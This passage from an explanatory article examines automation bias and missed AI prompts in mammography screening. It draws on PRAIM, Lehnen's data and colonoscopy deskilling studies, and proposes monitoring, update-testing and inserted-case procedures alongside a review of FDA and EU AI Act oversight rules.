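After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, they also recalled slightly fewer women. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that may never become invasive.

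The safety net accounts for much of the gain. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also for women with cancer.

The mammograms that the AI tagged normal are more informative about missing prompts. It tagged mammograms in both groups, so the published counts allow a rough comparison.

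| Mammograms tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 12.9 | 23.3 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 of these cancers instead of 20. We would expect such a shortfall if the tag led some of them to miss cancers. But the counts are small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.31 to 1.00.

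Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women tagged normal than radiologists in the control group did, before any adjustment for differences between sites and readers. This also doesn't fit simple deference to the tag, although Eisemann and colleagues suggest that labelling mammograms normal "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false recalls.

Selection could explain the shortfall in cancers instead. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because that viewer could enlarge all four images at once. This was common enough that the researchers had to change their planned analysis. If a radiologist also switched viewers after noticing something odd in a mammogram tagged normal, a cancer found in that mammogram could have counted towards the control group even though no one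 had missed it.

Radiologists read these mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so some of this difference may be due to the images being easier to read. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI software, and the other reader's independent opinion may have limited any harm.

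Even if the tag caused all 16 of the missing cancers, that is a small number compared with the roughly 260 extra cancers that the overall estimate implies for the AI group. PRAIM's main result barely depends on what happens with mammograms tagged normal. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated it as though nobody had read those mammograms, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group. A programme could therefore report a large benefit even if its readers missed every cancer on the mammograms that the AI had tagged normal.

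Both groups' counts also leave out cancers that no one found, which the researchers plan to look for after two to three years of follow-up. Until they report interval cancers separately for mammograms tagged normal, PRAIM can't show whether the tag caused readers to miss more cancers.

### How few missed cancers one site sees

A single site has far less data than either study. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, counted the cancers that an AI missed at a German screening unit with six sites. Two radiologists read the mammograms of each of the 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results, so missing prompts could not have influenced them. The radiologists and the AI together found 115 cancers. The AI missed 13, of which the average radiologist reading alone would have found 8.5.

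The table below shows the counts those rates give for a site that screens 10,000 women a year. The last row assumes that missing prompts lower a reader's sensitivity by 25 percentage points, as in the example above.

| One site in one year | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Found by radiologists or AI | 75 |
| Missed by the AI | 8.5 |
| Missed by the AI but found by one reader without AI | 5.5 |
| Missed by the AI but found by one reader with AI | 3.4 |

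The site would have to notice a fall from 5.5 to 3.4 cancers a year. By chance alone, a site that expects 5.5 would find three or fewer about one year in five. The true number of cancers missed by the AI would also be somewhat higher, because Lehnen's count leaves out those that both radiologists missed too.

These few cancers may matter more than a count of them would show, because four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Only the AI found another ten cancers, and none was triple-negative: one was DCIS and nine were of a slower-growing type. These numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that each extra cancer found makes up for one missed.

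Sites would have to pool their data to measure the effect directly. At Lehnen's rates, finding 200 cancers that the tool missed would require screening about 235,000 women. If the programme hid the tool's output for a random half of the women, it could estimate the loss to within about 13 percentage points. Random assignment would also avoid the self-selection that complicated PRAIM. Until the programme has found enough of these cancers, each site needs other ways to notice a problem.

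### A monitoring procedure

To monitor the tool's effect on readers, the hospital should record four things for each examination: the reader's opinion before seeing the tool's output, the position of any finding the reader marked, what the tool then displayed, and the reader's final decision. It should also keep the software version, the threshold and the scores of findings that fell below it. Without those scores, nobody can later tell whether a missed cancer scored just under the threshold or was not detected by the tool at all.

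The log needs to record the position of each mark as well as the score for the whole case. In Lehnen's study, one of the 13 cancers was in a woman's left breast, but her mammogram got the highest score because of a finding in the right. A log of scores alone would count this cancer as a success for the tool. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven studies of AI in breast screening and found that only one reported location errors.

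The first opinion is useful only if the reader forms it before seeing any output. PRAIM's "normal" tag was visible before the radiologist opened the mammogram, so it could have influenced any first opinion recorded there. The experiments on search also found that readers who expect marks may search less, so the log will not show some of the harm.

When a woman later develops an interval cancer, reviewers can use the log to work out what may have gone wrong.

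| What the tool showed | Reader's first opinion of the cancer | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| No mark on the cancer | Suspicious | The reader dropped the finding because it had no mark |
| No mark on the cancer | Not reported | The reader and the tool both missed it, or it was invisible |
| Mark on the cancer | Suspicious | The reader or a colleague later judged it harmless |
| Mark on the cancer | Not reported | The reader dismissed a correct mark |

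The first row is the clearest sign of automation bias, although a second look at an ambiguous shadow can also change a reader's mind. The second row is harder to interpret because many interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who reviewed 46 interval cancers found no sign of cancer in 19 and judged that 18 had been clearly visible or had shown a significant sign. The AI marked the right place in 16 and only the wrong place in 11.

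Other reviews have found different proportions. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* studied women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI correctly marked three of 18 interval cancers, marked the wrong place in seven, and gave the other eight a low score. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* classed 37 of 119 Swiss interval cancers as potentially missed. None of these figures measures automation bias, because they don't show what the readers would have done without the tool.

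Reviewers who know where a cancer appeared will find it easier to see on the old mammogram. The hospital should mix these mammograms with normal ones and hide the tool's output until the reviewers have judged what was visible. At MASAI's rate, a hospital would have about 16 interval cancers for every 10,000 women it screened. If 39% were visible in retrospect, as in the review of 46, it could learn from about six.

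More common events can give an earlier warning. In PRAIM, about 5% of the mammograms that the AI tagged normal were referred for discussion with colleagues by at least one reader. At a site that screens 10,000 women a year, that would be about 290 referrals. The site would quickly notice if that number halved in the months after it introduced a new tool. A fall would not prove harm, because most of these referrals are false alarms. But the site could ask independent readers to check a sample of the mammograms that readers no longer refer. It could also track how long readers spend on unmarked images, and how often they drop a finding after the tool marks nothing.

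#### Testing again after an update

A tool's performance can change without anyone at the hospital choosing to change it. During PRAIM, the manufacturer updated the software ten times and the underlying AI models three times. Zeng and colleagues warn that updates to imaging equipment can also change an AI's output by altering images in ways people don't notice.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an older version of the model gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figure barely changed (45.0% and 44.5%). The update therefore halved the share of missing prompts among cancers that readers had already found, but did not reduce it among those they had missed. Readers who learn that the tool has improved may trust an unmarked image more, even though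 the tool is no better at marking interval cancers.

A tool can also behave differently at a new site. When researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, its scores shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each of two centres to choose a threshold that suited the local recall rate.

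A sample of 10,000 is large enough to estimate how many healthy women the tool will mark, but it contains only about 75 cancers, so its estimate of sensitivity is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. An editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues also singled out updates for local testing. To estimate an update's sensitivity more precisely, a hospital should add all the cancers it has diagnosed in recent years, including interval cancers. It can then run the old and new versions on the same images and list every cancer that gained or lost a mark. If the new version misses a different kind of cancer, readers need to see examples before they start using it.

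#### Inserting test cases

Rerunning the tool on old images shows how its output has changed, but not how readers will respond to it. One way to test their responses is to mix old cases with known outcomes into the normal worklist. Airport security does something similar. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells operators whether they spotted the weapons.

A reader who judges 5,000 mammograms a year would normally see about four cancers that the tool missed. Inserting one more such cancer for every 250 mammograms would add 20 a year, so ten readers would provide 200 readings. The hospital would still need many different cancers, but it could separate the effect of a missing prompt from the difficulty of the cancer by hiding the tool's output from half of the readers on each case.

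Inserted cases take up reading time and could make readers more alert than usual, because twenty extra cancers would raise the rate a reader sees from about 7.5 to 11.5 per 1,000 mammograms. The software must remove each test case as soon as the reader answers, so that nobody sends a recall letter to the woman whose old mammogram was used. No mammography trial described here has tried this method, so a hospital should pilot it on a small scale.

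### When the tool is switched off

Readers see the same unmarked image whether a tool marks nothing or is switched off, but the risks differ. They can mistake a missing mark for evidence only when the tool is on. When it is off, the risk is that they have lost some skill through regular use of the tool, which AHRQ calls deskilling.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight growths on the screen. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Sánchez also reviews, compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the doctors' centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

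The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. It also involved only 19 endoscopists at four centres and covered a few months, which is too short to show whether any loss would last.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

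| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI significantly helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Their detection rate was higher afterwards than before, mostly because those who found the most polyps performed more of the later colonoscopies. The difference almost disappeared after adjustment. Inexperienced doctors would also normally improve with practice over two years, which could hide some loss of skill.

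The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss of two to five percentage points would be compatible with both results. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to miss.

Deskilling would also distort later tests of missing prompts. Suppose that before a hospital adopts a tool, its readers find 70% of the cancers the tool misses. After two years of use, they find 60% of such cancers with the tool switched off and 45% when it is on but marks nothing. Comparing these two later results would show a loss of 15 percentage points, although the readers' detection rate has fallen by 25 points since before the tool was adopted. A hospital should therefore test its readers before it introduces a tool and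 keep the results. Regular sessions without the tool would show whether readers could still manage if it broke down.

### What regulators ask

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four legal conditions. One is that it must not analyse medical images or signals, so tools that mark mammograms or interpret ECGs count as devices. Another is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* discussed automation bias by name, particularly for urgent decisions. The January 2026 revision is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, but the legal conditions stayed the same.

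A language model that gives reasons for its advice can appear to meet the second condition, but clinicians may not be able to check those reasons in the time available.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* guidance describes the reader study that a manufacturer may have to submit for a tool that marks images. The study can use an enriched test set, and its main result is the readers' overall performance with and without the tool. A buyer should therefore also ask for readers' results on the cancers the tool missed. The FDA also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to an AI model, so a hospital should ask for a contract that requires notice of each update.

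Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk because it already needs an independent assessment as a medical device.

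These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets no limit on how many errors a tool may cause and does not require a reader study. A manufacturer might try to meet the awareness duty with a warning in the manual, but the experiments on warnings suggest that this would do little to reduce the errors clinicians make when a prompt is missing.
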